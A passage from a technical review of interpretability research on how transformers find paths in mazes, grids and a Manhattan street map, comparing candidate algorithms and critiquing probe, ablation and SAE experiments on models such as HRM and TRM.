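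| Round | Newly reached cells |
|---|---|
| Start | (1,0) |
| 1 | (1,1), (2,0) |
| 2 | (1,2) through (1,1); (2,1) through (2,0) |

The spread reaches (1,2) in round 2 through (1,1), so (1,1) is the next step. The model also has to record which neighbour the spread came through. A single chain of parents records this automatically.

The number of layers is also a tighter limit in mazes. Jirpy has twelve layers, so after gathering the connections it could cover at most eleven steps in this way, while a path in a 6×6 maze can have up to 35. A model that relied only on this method should do worse when the target is far from a choice. Jirpy's accuracy seems roughly constant across path lengths, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a long path can still have all its difficult choices close to the target.

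Merging sets of reachable nodes would relax the limit. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles and developed a method for reconstructing which attention operations each answer depended on. They found that the vector for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it. When a layer combines the sets of two nodes, the distance covered can double. Starting from one step, a model could cover 64 steps after six rounds of merging, which is enough for any path in a 6×6 maze. Ma and Sojoudi, in theoretical work on depth-first search, likewise construct transformers in which each additional layer doubles how far the model can look ahead before a move.

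The trained models didn't always merge the largest sets available. One trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no more. The training graphs also strongly affected what the models learned. Ordinary random graphs mostly have lookaheads of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them failed when it had to look further. Depth-first mazes should be better for teaching longer lookaheads because they tend to have long branches.

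Two differences make it uncertain whether the result carries over to mazes. Saparov and colleagues let every token attend to every other token, while a maze model's tokens can only attend to earlier ones, so an early entry in the connection list can't collect cells from later entries. Brinkmann and colleagues used this restriction too, but they analysed only prompts that list a tree's edges from the leaves up to the root, which suits a method that climbs the tree, whereas a maze prompt lists its connections in random order.

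*From Memories to Maps (2025)* examines a transformer that has to find a reward in tree-shaped mazes, given a context of remembered moves. The memories on the path to the reward become distinguishable from the rest, and the pattern across layers suggests that this marking spreads outwards from the reward. The model then seems to check whether the current location is on the marked path. A maze model couldn't mark its connection list this way, because the list comes before the target. It would have to keep the marks at the end of the prompt or in the path itself.

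### Spectral distance

Cohen and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step search in their two-layer transformers, which find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. They propose that the models place the edges in a space where distance reflects how far apart the edges are in the graph, and then always take the edge closest to the target.

The proposal uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. For a maze, its nodes are the connections. From this graph one can build a matrix called the normalized Laplacian:

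L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

A records which connections share a cell, D holds the number of such partners for each connection, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly from one connection to the next, so connections near each other tend to have similar values. For the example maze, the first of these eigenvectors is:

| Connection | Value |
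|---|---|
| (0,0) ↔ (0,1) | 0.34 |
| (0,1) ↔ (0,2) | 0.41 |
| (0,2) ↔ (1,2) | 0.28 |
| (1,2) ↔ (2,2) | 0.15 |
| (1,2) ↔ (1,1) | 0.03 |
| (1,1) ↔ (1,0) | −0.31 |
| (1,0) ↔ (2,0) | −0.56 |
| (2,0) ↔ (2,1) | −0.46 |

The algorithm, which Cohen and colleagues call Spectral Line Navigation, compares the connections of the current cell with those of the target. At (1,2), with the target at (1,0), the nearest target connection has the value −0.31. The connection to (1,1) is 0.34 away from it, the one to the dead end (2,2) is 0.46 away, and the one back to (0,2) is 0.59 away. The algorithm correctly picks (1,1).

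However, the algorithm makes a mistake earlier, at (0,1). The connection back to (0,0) is 0.65 from the target and the one forward to (0,2) is 0.72, so the algorithm turns back. Cohen and colleagues found that this single eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of their graphs, and they added more eigenvectors for the rest. Ruling out the previous cell would also solve the problem here. Their transformers appear to do something similar, since the heads that attend to the current node's edges give less weight to the edge just taken.

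Two results support the proposal. Distances between the model's edge vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances computed from four eigenvectors, and the algorithm solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the model. The second result is weak evidence, because any good path-finding algorithm would score close to 100%. Checking whether the algorithm and the model fail on the same graphs would be more informative.

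A token after an early edge can't contain information about later edges, so Cohen and colleagues averaged the distances over 100 shuffled and relabelled versions of each graph. The distances available to the model in any single prompt are less accurate. The researchers also didn't edit the edge vectors to see whether the path changes, so they showed only a correlation between these distances and the model's choices.

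They did make one successful prediction from their account, that the model needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges. Graphs with ten nodes have up to 45 edges. Models of width 64 or more learned the task, but a model of width 32 learned it only when the graphs had 25 edges or fewer. Even the narrowest maze model has 128 dimensions, and a 6×6 maze has at most 35 connections, so width wouldn't rule out the method.

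Spies and colleagues' findings on Terry fit the spectral-distance explanation less well. After the first layer, Terry represents a given connection with the same feature in every maze, whereas the connection's spectral position depends on all the other connections in the maze. If Terry uses spectral distances, it has to compute them in a later layer.

### Dead-end filling

A third method is to eliminate dead ends. A cell with only one connection can't be on the path unless it is the origin or the target, so it can be crossed out. This may turn its neighbour into a new dead end. In a loop-free maze, repeating the step until nothing changes leaves exactly the path.

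In the example maze, with origin (0,0) and target (1,0), the first round removes (2,1) and (2,2). This turns (2,0) into a dead end, and the second round removes it. The remaining six cells are the path. After the first round, (1,1) is already the only way forward from (1,2).

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested this order on transformers trained as masked diffusion models, which start with every answer position hidden and can fill the positions in any order. The three-layer model had to predict whether each open cell of a 10×10 loop-free maze was on the path, rather than write the path cell by cell. Such a model normally fills in the positions it is most confident about first. Kim and No compared this with an order that followed dead-end filling.

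They tried three training schemes. One hid positions at random, while PAPL and PUMA each adapted training to the confidence-based order. The table gives the share of mazes solved completely, grouped by the longest stretch of the path without a fork:

| Training | Stretch of at least 30 cells: by confidence | Dead ends first | Stretch of at least 60 cells: by confidence | Dead ends first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
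| Random | 98.8% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 100% |
| PAPL | 89.8% | 99.3% | 56.0% | 100% |
| PUMA | 87.0% | 93.4% | 67.5% | 98.5% |

Kim and No explain that in a very long corridor, a cell on the path looks just like one in a side passage because neither end is in view. Filling dead ends first removes the ambiguity. This order helps the randomly trained model only on these unusual mazes, and makes it slightly worse on the 30-cell mazes.

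The experiment shows that the models can use this order well, but not that they discovered it, because a separate program computes it from the maze. Each time the program selects a cell in a side branch, the labels already filled in make that cell an obvious dead end, so most of the search has happened outside the model. *Library of Layers (LoL) (2026)* has a similar limitation as evidence, because its transformer learns dead-end filling from training text that writes out the steps of five maze strategies.

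A maze model that used dead-end filling internally could count each cell's connections while reading the list, because whether a cell has only one connection doesn't depend on the endpoints. But it would have to avoid removing the origin and the target, which the prompt identifies only after the list ends.

### Telling the candidates apart

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on hallway, jirpy, Stan or Terry. Spies and colleagues showed that switching on a connection can change the path, but they didn't identify how the model chooses a path.

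The methods do predict different difficulties. Spreading out from the target takes longer when the target is far from the fork, while dead-end filling takes longer when the wrong branches are long. Three choices in the example maze separate them:

| Choice | Steps to the target | Longest wrong branch | Rounds of spreading | Rounds of merging | Rounds of dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
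| At (1,2), coming from (0,2), target (1,0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At (1,2), coming from (0,2), target (2,1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| At the origin (1,1), target (0,0) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Researchers could generate many larger mazes in which these lengths vary independently and measure how often a model chooses the correct branch. If accuracy fell with the distance to the target but not with the length of the wrong branches, dead-end filling would be an unlikely explanation. Spectral distance doesn't involve rounds, but researchers could compute in advance which mazes should cause errors if the model relied on it.

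Watching only the output is a poor substitute for such tests. *TACIT (2026)* studies a diffusion transformer that draws solutions onto images of mazes. In all 20 samples, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same moment, which the paper takes as decisive evidence that the model does not build the solution step by step. But a model could solve a maze step by step in its internal vectors and draw the path only after finishing.

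The connection features allow a more direct test. With the origin at (1,1) and the target at (0,0), the correct first step is to (1,2). Switching on a false connection between (1,0) and (0,0) makes (1,0) the correct first step, although the connections of (1,1) haven't changed. A model that used only the current cell's connections should not change its first step. If Terry's first step did change, even when the false connection was much further away, it would have to depend on connections well beyond the current cell. Blocking heads one layer at a time could then show how that information reaches the origin.

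## Models that refine the whole grid repeatedly

Hallway, jirpy, Stan and Terry all receive a maze as a list of connections and output the path one cell at a time. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, receives the maze as a grid, marks the whole path at once and revises it over many passes. Researchers have also looked for readable facts and usable features in HRM, but so far they have had less success using them to change its behaviour than Spies and colleagues had with Terry.

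### A grid with one token per cell

HRM's mazes are 30×30 grids, which become sequences of 900 tokens. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, list the five symbols: wall, free, start, goal and path. A wall fills a whole cell in this format instead of lying between two cells, so the 3×3 example maze needs a 5×5 grid:

```
input            output
S . . . .        S * * * *
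# # # # .        # # # # *
G . . . .        G * * * *
. # # # .        . # # # .
. . . # .        . . . # .
```

For each cell, HRM keeps two vectors of 512 numbers. Together, the first vectors of all the cells make up the low-level state z_L, and the second ones make up the high-level state z_H. With x for the embedded maze, the two update equations are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

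where f_L and f_H are separate four-layer transformers that add their second input to their first. HRM updates z_L twice and then z_H once, and does all of this twice. These six updates make up one segment. An output layer then turns z_H into a symbol for every cell, and both states carry over to the next segment, up to a total of 16. Training scores the output after every segment, so each one learns to produce a complete answer.

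Attention in HRM runs in both directions. From the first layer onwards, any cell can therefore use information from any other, including the start and the goal, unlike an entry in a connection list.

The name "hierarchical" reflects the idea that z_H is for slow planning and z_L is for fast, detailed computation. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives a simpler interpretation, in which z_H is the current solution and z_L is working memory that helps improve it. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps both states but updates them with a single two-layer network. On the Maze-Hard test set, TRM solves 85.3% of mazes with 7 million parameters, while HRM solves 74.5% with 27 million. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, and every shortest path is longer than 110.

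Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained both models under matched conditions and found that TRM solved 80.0% of mazes and HRM solved 71.1%. A comparison model without repeated updates solved 8.0%. They also found that one shared network did better on mazes than separate high-level and low-level networks with the same total number of parameters. Repeated updates therefore seem to matter much more than the hierarchy.

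### Most paths appear within two segments

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tracked HRM's output on 300 mazes. They counted a path as valid if it joined the start to the goal without crossing a wall or branching. After the first segment, 24.7% of the outputs contained a valid path. This share rose to 88.7% after the second segment and then levelled off near 93%.

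This speed limits how HRM could be finding the path. One segment has six updates of four layers each, so two segments have 48 layers. If each layer extended a search by one cell, a search from both the start and the goal would cover at most 96 steps, which is too few for these mazes. HRM must connect longer stretches at once, perhaps by merging pieces of path or by filling many dead ends in parallel, but these experiments don't show which.

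Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's internal state from segment to segment. On hard Sudoku puzzles, it often stays near a wrong answer for many segments and then suddenly jumps to the right one. On Maze-Hard this hardly ever happens, because HRM finds nearly all its solutions very early. Most of its failures come from instability, where the state keeps changing instead of settling. Less often, the state settles on a wrong answer.

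The failures are also specific to one set of weights. When Ren and Liu took a majority vote among ten copies of HRM saved at different points in training, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 92.1%. Adding a second version of each maze, with the start and goal swapped, raised it to 93.3%. Swapping alone gave only 76.7%.

Some of these failures may be harmless. The 74.5% counts only outputs that exactly match the stored answer, while Rodrigues and Kang found valid paths in 92.4% of the 1,000 test mazes. If both figures hold for the same trained model, about 70% of the outputs counted as failures are valid routes. HRM might sometimes be switching between two valid routes, which would look like instability in its internal state.

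### What a probe can show when the input marks the walls

Decoding the walls from a single token was a substantial result for Jirpy because its prompt doesn't mention walls. In HRM, each cell's input token already marks whether the cell is a wall, and the model adds the embedded maze to z_L again at every low-level update. Finding the walls with a probe in HRM shows only that the network has retained its input.

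Whether a cell is on the path is a better question, because no single input token contains the answer. Whether the start and goal are connected in the model's output is better still, because it depends on many cells at once. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes for all of these on HRM's two states:

| Fact about the maze or the output | z_H, first segment | z_H, last segment | z_L, first segment | z_L, last segment |
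|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell is a wall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cell is on the correct path | 98.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Output connects start and goal | 78.6% | 94.5% | 61.2% | 92.3% |
| Output path is valid | 84.6% | 95.7% | 68.3% | 92.1% |
| Output is exactly right | 85.7% | 77.5% | 76.1% | 75.8% |

The path probes clearly find more than the input. With at least 110 of the 900 cells on the path, always guessing "off the path" would score no more than about 88% on evenly sampled cells. The result for z_H is still unsurprising, because the output layer has to read the path from that state. No output layer reads z_L, but z_L receives z_H at every update, so its path information may be copied from z_H.

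The accuracies of the whole-path probes look more impressive than they are, because most outputs at a given segment fall into one class. After the first segment, always answering "invalid" would score about 75%, which is nine points below the probe on z_H but above the one on z_L. By the last segment, 92% to 93% of the outputs are valid, so always answering "valid" would do about as well as the probe on z_L and only about three points worse than the one on z_H. The z_H probe's advantage over a fixed guess therefore shrinks as its accuracy rises from 84.6% to 95.7%, so the rise doesn't mean that z_H contains more and more information about validity.

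The same caution applies to the Sudoku probes. They use z_H after the last segment to detect repeated digits in a row, column or box with 87.5% to 88.3% accuracy. They also detect whether a cell's digit is correct with 82.5% accuracy, but about 82% of the digits are correct, so always guessing "correct" would score almost as well.

### Removing a state or replacing it

To find out which state HRM depends on, Rodrigues and Kang set one state to zero while the model was running, or replaced it with the same state from another puzzle. They number the segments from step 0 to step 15. The table gives changes in percentage points, from starting values of 92% to 93.5% for mazes and 78% to 82% for Sudoku:

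| Intervention | Maze: valid paths | Sudoku: correct cells |
|---|---|---|
| z_H zeroed at every step | −32.5 | −19.3 |
| z_L zeroed at every step | −8.5 | −19.3 |
| z_H zeroed at step 15 only | −38.5 | −26.0 |
| z_L zeroed at any one tested step | at most −4.5 | at most −1.0 |
| z_H from another puzzle at step 4 | −0.8 | −60.6 |
| z_L from another puzzle at step 4 | −43.2 | −2.3 |
| z_H from another puzzle at step 15 | −26 | −66.7 |

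Other measures, such as the share of correct tokens, would have hidden most of the damage to the maze solutions. Zeroing z_H at every step lowers that share by only 0.8 points, because most tokens just repeat the walls and free cells of the input. Yet a single wrong cell can break a path of more than 110 cells.

When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed z_H at the last step, about 55% of the outputs still had a valid path. The output layer reads only z_H, so the last segment must have rebuilt much of it from the maze and z_L. When they zeroed z_H earlier, HRM had more segments in which to recover, and at step 12 the loss was only 2.5 points. A small loss at an early step therefore doesn't mean that z_H contained nothing useful at the time.

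Replacing z_L with another maze's z_L does far more damage than removing it, which HRM can tolerate for one step. The replacement lowers the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points (from step 4 onward according to the main text, at every tested step according to the appendix). This is good evidence that later updates use what z_L contains. It also suggests that z_L carries over between segments, as Rodrigues and Kang and Jolicoeur-Martineau describe. Ren and Liu instead describe HRM as resetting z_L at the start of every segment, which would make lasting damage hard to explain.

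Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the intermediate path in mazes, while z_H carries the solution in Sudoku. The Sudoku conclusion is well supported, because replacing z_H with another puzzle's pushes the answer towards that puzzle's digits and even overwrites some of the given ones. The maze result shows only that replacing z_L with another maze's breaks the path. The replacement carries the other maze's walls as well as its path, and the conflicting walls alone could break the path.

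A cleaner test would take z_L from the same maze with a different goal. The walls would then match, and only the route information would differ. If z_L holds the path, HRM should start to draw the route to the other goal.

### Removing probe directions and SAE features

Zeroing a whole state removes everything it contains about the maze. To test individual facts, Rodrigues and Kang removed only the direction that a probe had learned:

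z ← z − (z · w)w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This leaves the vector with no component along w and changes nothing at right angles to it. In mazes and in Sudoku, removing these directions had little effect, and removing the same number of random directions did about as much.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that being able to read a fact from HRM doesn't show that HRM uses it. That is right, but the experiment doesn't show that HRM ignores these facts either. Removing a direction for walls from z_L has little effect if the next update adds the maze again. A fact can also be readable along several directions, so removing one may not remove the fact.

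The probe directions are some evidence of this second problem. For z_H, separately trained probes for path membership had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. For dead ends the average was only 0.02, so each new probe found an almost unrelated direction. Removing one of these directions therefore provides very little evidence about dead ends in general. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information about dead ends was gone.

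The researchers then trained SAEs with 2,048 features on HRM's states. They set the 50 most strongly active features to zero, decoded the result and let HRM continue. In 300 mazes, this lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 points. Removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.35 points, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). In Sudoku, removing the top features lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing random ones lowered it by about 3.4. Rodrigues and Kang interpret this as a sign that HRM spreads its computation over the whole state instead of relying on a small set of features.

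A simpler explanation is that most of the loss may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the vector, in which case it hardly matters which features the researchers remove. Both losses include any damage from reconstruction because they are measured against the untouched model.

Several details fit this explanation. In the dictionary with reported activity, 704 features never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets came from a dictionary like this, about 44 of the 50 features in each set would have been almost or completely inactive, and setting them to zero would have changed almost nothing. In Sudoku, removing 32 features also lowered performance by about 12 points, whether they were top or random features, while removing 50 lowered it by less than 4. It's hard to see why removing more features would do less harm if the features themselves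 were responsible.

One version of HRM learned Sudoku with gradients passing through every update in a segment, instead of the usual shortcut of passing them through only the last two. Removing the top 50 features lowered its cell accuracy by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63. Rodrigues and Kang use this result to argue that the shortcut isn't why the computation looks distributed. But a poor reconstruction would also produce two losses this large and this close. Inserting the reconstruction with every feature left in place, as Spies and colleagues did in their models, would show whether that is the cause.

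### How far an update reaches

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested the idea that z_H handles the overall plan while z_L handles local details. They added random noise to the vector of one cell on the path and measured how much the vectors of other cells changed. Their score is

locality = change at cells within one step along the path ÷ total change

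A score of 1 would mean the noise affects only the cell and its immediate neighbours on the path. If the change were spread evenly, the score would be 0.026, or three cells out of about 115, so the measurement appears to cover only cells on the path. If so, it doesn't show how much an update affects side branches, which a model has to rule out.

In 50 mazes, noise in HRM's high-level state had a locality of 0.373, which is 14 times the value for an even spread, although more than 60% of the change still landed further away. In TRM, locality was 0.580 for the high-level state and only 0.032 for the low-level one. The same network produces both states, so the difference must come from its inputs. These results are the opposite of what the names "high-level" and "low-level" suggest, at least within a single cycle of updates. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed noise in the high-level state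 into the next cycle, it spread more widely, and in TRM the locality fell to 0.039.

With this pattern, HRM could build a long path by writing mostly local information in each high-level update and carrying it to distant cells in later low-level updates. However, which state is more local depends on the measure. Using derivatives, which capture the effect of tiny changes, Miyanishi and Morimura found that HRM's low-level output on mazes was more local than its high-level output (0.331 against 0.225). This measure counts only each cell's influence on itself, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other.

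They also trained SAEs on both states and found some features that match parts of a maze. For example, removing one HRM feature mainly affected a particular pair of corridors. They present such features as readable hypotheses, since many other influential features didn't clearly match any part of the maze. Even so, the example is a reason not to conclude from Rodrigues and Kang's random comparisons that HRM has no interpretable maze features.

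### Why the edits in Terry worked

Switching on one feature in Terry can make it route the path through a connection that the prompt doesn't list. No experiment on HRM or TRM described here has produced a comparable result, though much of this difference may come from the methods. Spies and colleagues identified the feature for a particular connection, then predicted which path Terry would take. Rodrigues and Kang chose features by how strongly they activated and measured the general damage from removing them. They only removed features, which was less reliable in Terry than switching them on.

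The input format probably matters as well. Terry gathers both cells of a connection at one semicolon, which favours a separate feature for each connection. In HRM, each vector belongs to one cell of the grid, and neighbouring free cells are always connected, so HRM could use the same "free" or "on the path" direction at all 900 positions. A search for one feature per connection would then fail even if HRM represented the maze perfectly.

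Edits are harder to sustain in HRM than in Terry. Terry's layers run once for each new token, while HRM adds the original maze to z_L four times per segment and runs for up to 16 segments, any of which could undo an edit. An edit that contradicts the input would probably have to be repeated at every low-level update. In the 5×5 grid above, researchers could repeatedly replace the low-level vector of the wall cell directly below the start with one from a free cell. If HRM's path depends on that vector, the path should go straight down to the goal in two steps instead of taking the ten-step detour.

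Maze size is a less convincing explanation. HRM's mazes are far larger than Terry's, but Rodrigues and Kang got similar results when they removed probe directions and SAE features in Sudoku, which has only 81 cells. The amount of training data could matter more. HRM learned from only 1,000 mazes, while hallway and jirpy learned from millions. More variety might lead a model to represent each part of a maze separately.

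No study described here tests these possible causes of the difference between Terry and HRM separately. Researchers could train HRM and a model like Terry on the same small mazes, once as connection lists and once as grids, and make the same targeted edits in all four trained models. If the edits worked in both models with lists and in neither with grids, the format would be the likely cause. If they worked only in the model like Terry, whatever the format, HRM's repeated updates would be the leading explanation. Researchers would also need to repeat the state replacements in TRM, because Rodrigues and Kang tested only HRM and the locality scores suggest that the two models divide the computation between their states differently.

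## Maps learned from walks and routes

HRM and the maze transformers all receive a full description of the maze. Other researchers have trained transformers on sequences of movements, with no list or drawing of what connects to what. The model then has to infer the layout from where the moves lead. Take a short walk through places with arbitrary names:

```
ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH ...
```

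The next name must be ab, although gh has never appeared next to ab in the text. If each position is a row and a column, the four moves add up to

(0,+1) + (+1,0) + (0,−1) + (−1,0) = (0,0)

so the walk has returned to its start. Looking up gh in the earlier text wouldn't give this answer. The model has to combine all four moves.

The training data determines where a model can get its map. If every sequence comes from the same environment, the model can learn the connections once and store them in its weights. If the environment changes with each sequence, the model has to assemble the map from the prompt, as jirpy does from a connection list. If the environment keeps its shape but the names of the places change, the model can store the shape in its weights but has to work out the names from the prompt.

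### Random walks and shortest paths on small grids

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied the mixed case in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, on a million 4×4 grids. The grids have no inner walls, so a model can store their shape in its weights. Each sequence gives the 16 nodes new two-letter names, so the model has to learn from the prompt which name belongs to which node.

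The Foraging Model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps by predicting each direction and node. SP-Hamiltonian received a walk that visits every node exactly once and learned to write the shortest path between two of the nodes. SP-Random Walk is the trained SP-Hamiltonian after further training on the same task, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context.

| Model | Test | On 4×4 grids | On 5×5 grids |
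|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging Model | next step of a walk | over 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% |
| SP-Hamiltonian | shortest path | 100% | 3.6% between opposite edges |
| SP-Random Walk | shortest path | over 97% | 78% between opposite edges, 42.2% overall |

The Foraging Model's scores aren't comparable with those of the other two models, because a random walk usually has several valid next steps, while a shortest path has to be right from beginning to end. It is fairer to compare the two shortest-path models, where the varied contexts helped a great deal. SP-Hamiltonian also failed completely when its context was longer or shorter than 16 nodes.

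The Foraging Model's accuracy is 100% after two or three steps, drops to 71% at around 11 steps and then recovers. Early in a walk, the model strongly favours reversing its last move. Baumgartner and colleagues think that it stops using this rule as the walk gets longer and then relies on a map. The nodes' arbitrary names may also contribute to the dip, because even a model with a perfect map couldn't predict the name of a node that the walk hasn't visited yet. Reversing avoids this problem because the text has just named the previous node.

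### Erasing the past directions

To find the layer at which the models no longer need the record of past moves, Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer at a time, but kept the node names and the final direction. In the walk above, this removes EAST, SOUTH and WEST and leaves NORTH. If the model still outputs ab, earlier layers must already have moved the necessary information to other tokens.

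In the Foraging Model, the effect of erasing the directions depends sharply on the layer. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy is close to zero when the researchers erase them in the early layers and 100% when they erase them at layer 8 or later. Going back and forth between two nodes needs much less processing, and accuracy on this task already reaches 100% when they erase the directions at layer 2.

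Linear probes for the row and column of each node improve over the same layers, from explaining 15% of the variation in the coordinates in layer 1 to about 93% in layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates are nearly perpendicular, as on an ordinary map.

In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovers gradually as the erasure moves to later layers, with no such jump. These models depend on the direction tokens in all 12 layers. This is true even of SP-Random Walk, although it performs much better on new grids. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the Foraging Model builds a self-sufficient map, while the shortest-path models keep working out positions from the moves.

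The erasure shows when information leaves the direction tokens, but not what form it takes afterwards. A model could produce the same result by copying each direction to the node name that follows it. But copying takes only one layer, as the connectivity heads in Stan and Terry show, so a jump as late as layer 8 suggests a longer computation. The probes suggest that this computation most likely produces coordinates. A stronger test would change a node's coordinates in the model and check whether the model then closes the loop at a different node.

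The comparison between the models is less reliable because their tasks and training differed. The Foraging Model only had to output the node that closes a loop, while the others had to produce a shortest path, which may require the directions for longer even in a model with a good map. Besides seeing different routes, the Foraging Model was trained to predict every step of its walks, while the shortest-path models were trained to predict only the final path. Training a shortest-path model on random-walk contexts from the start would help separate these influences.

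### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A map stored entirely in the weights is easier to study when the environment never changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as N or SW. It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so the model has to track the current position using streets it learned in training.

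Three models were each trained on a different kind of route between intersections: shortest paths, noisy shortest paths (which vary as if traffic had changed the best route), and random walks. The shortest-path model has 89.3 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each. All three produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

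Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treat equivalent situations alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passed if the model gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the other route. They call the share of pairs that passed compression precision. In a separate test, they replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones to simulate detours.

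| Training routes | Legal next move | Intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Even the random-walk model often failed under harsher detours. When the researchers forced it to take its lowest-ranked legal move 75% of the time, only 51% of its routes were valid.

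The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program accepts every legal move as a real street. When it reaches an illegal move, it adds a false street, placed so that as many of the following moves as possible fit the map. From 6,400 routes by the random-walk model, it drew a tangle of streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into real routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

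### A faithful map inside the random-walk model

*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the same random-walk model from the inside and finds a largely accurate map. For each intersection v, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄

Comparing a new vector with these directions identifies the taxi's current intersection. At layer 18, this method is at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

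To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers moved the taxi inside the model. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the vector h at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

After the edit, the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections instead. The edit is much like switching on a connection in Terry, except that it changes the model's representation of the taxi's location, not its representation of the map.

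The directions also contain information about the streets. Passing them through the model's output step gives exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model also represents where the streets lead, the researchers trained probes to predict the next intersection from the current vector and a move. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. In a stricter test, the researchers added one intersection's direction, gave the model a move and recorded which other direction grew most. That direction belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

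The evidence is strongest for the intersections and their legal moves, and somewhat weaker for where each street leads. Averaging over many visits shows what the model has learned about Manhattan, but it also removes much of the noise present on any single ride, so the signal available to the model is not always as clean as the averages.

### Tracking the taxi and finding the destination

A model needs the taxi's current position to use its map. The random-walk model updates its estimate of that position from the positions it recorded over the last several moves. Removing those recorded positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves reduced the share of correctly decoded intersections from 99.8% to 14.8%, while removing the features for the past moves left it at 99.0%. The Foraging Model, which also learned from random walks, likewise no longer needs its past direction tokens once it has computed positions.

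The model chooses among the legal moves using a pair of directions in the residual stream, which the researchers call a goal compass, that encode the bearing of the destination. Without the compass, the model reached distant destinations 23% of the time instead of 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The street map is therefore at least partly separate from the ability to head for a destination.

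### How a good map can produce bad routes

The model has to fit directions for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. The directions overlap, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. This is usually harmless as long as the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens and the noise grows, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position.

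Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so a model that mistakes one for another often still makes a legal move. It can then use the recent positions to correct the mistake. In the last two layers of the Foraging Model, nodes also cluster by the moves available from them, with all four central nodes in a single cluster.

The routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map made such errors more likely. The origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Some rides were still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 or more moves. These situations make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test, but 57.4% of the illegal moves.

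Errors in tracking the taxi's position could also explain why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the control. After a random error in a genuine route, the remaining moves still fit streets near the taxi's true position. If the model has confused that position with another, the remaining moves may fit a different neighbourhood. The program would then draw a long false street to that neighbourhood, even though the model never represented such a street.

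The low compression precision has a similar cause. For all 146 pairs of routes, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from the model after each route, including for the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The errors mostly arise during the long continuations, after the model has correctly represented both routes as leading to the same place. Consistent with this, Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model scored 100% when they compared continuations of a single move.

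As a final check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test | Original model | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with 75% forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. The edit also gives the model the correct answer to part of its task, so the gains show how much the model would benefit from better tracking but don't show that it could track better on its own.

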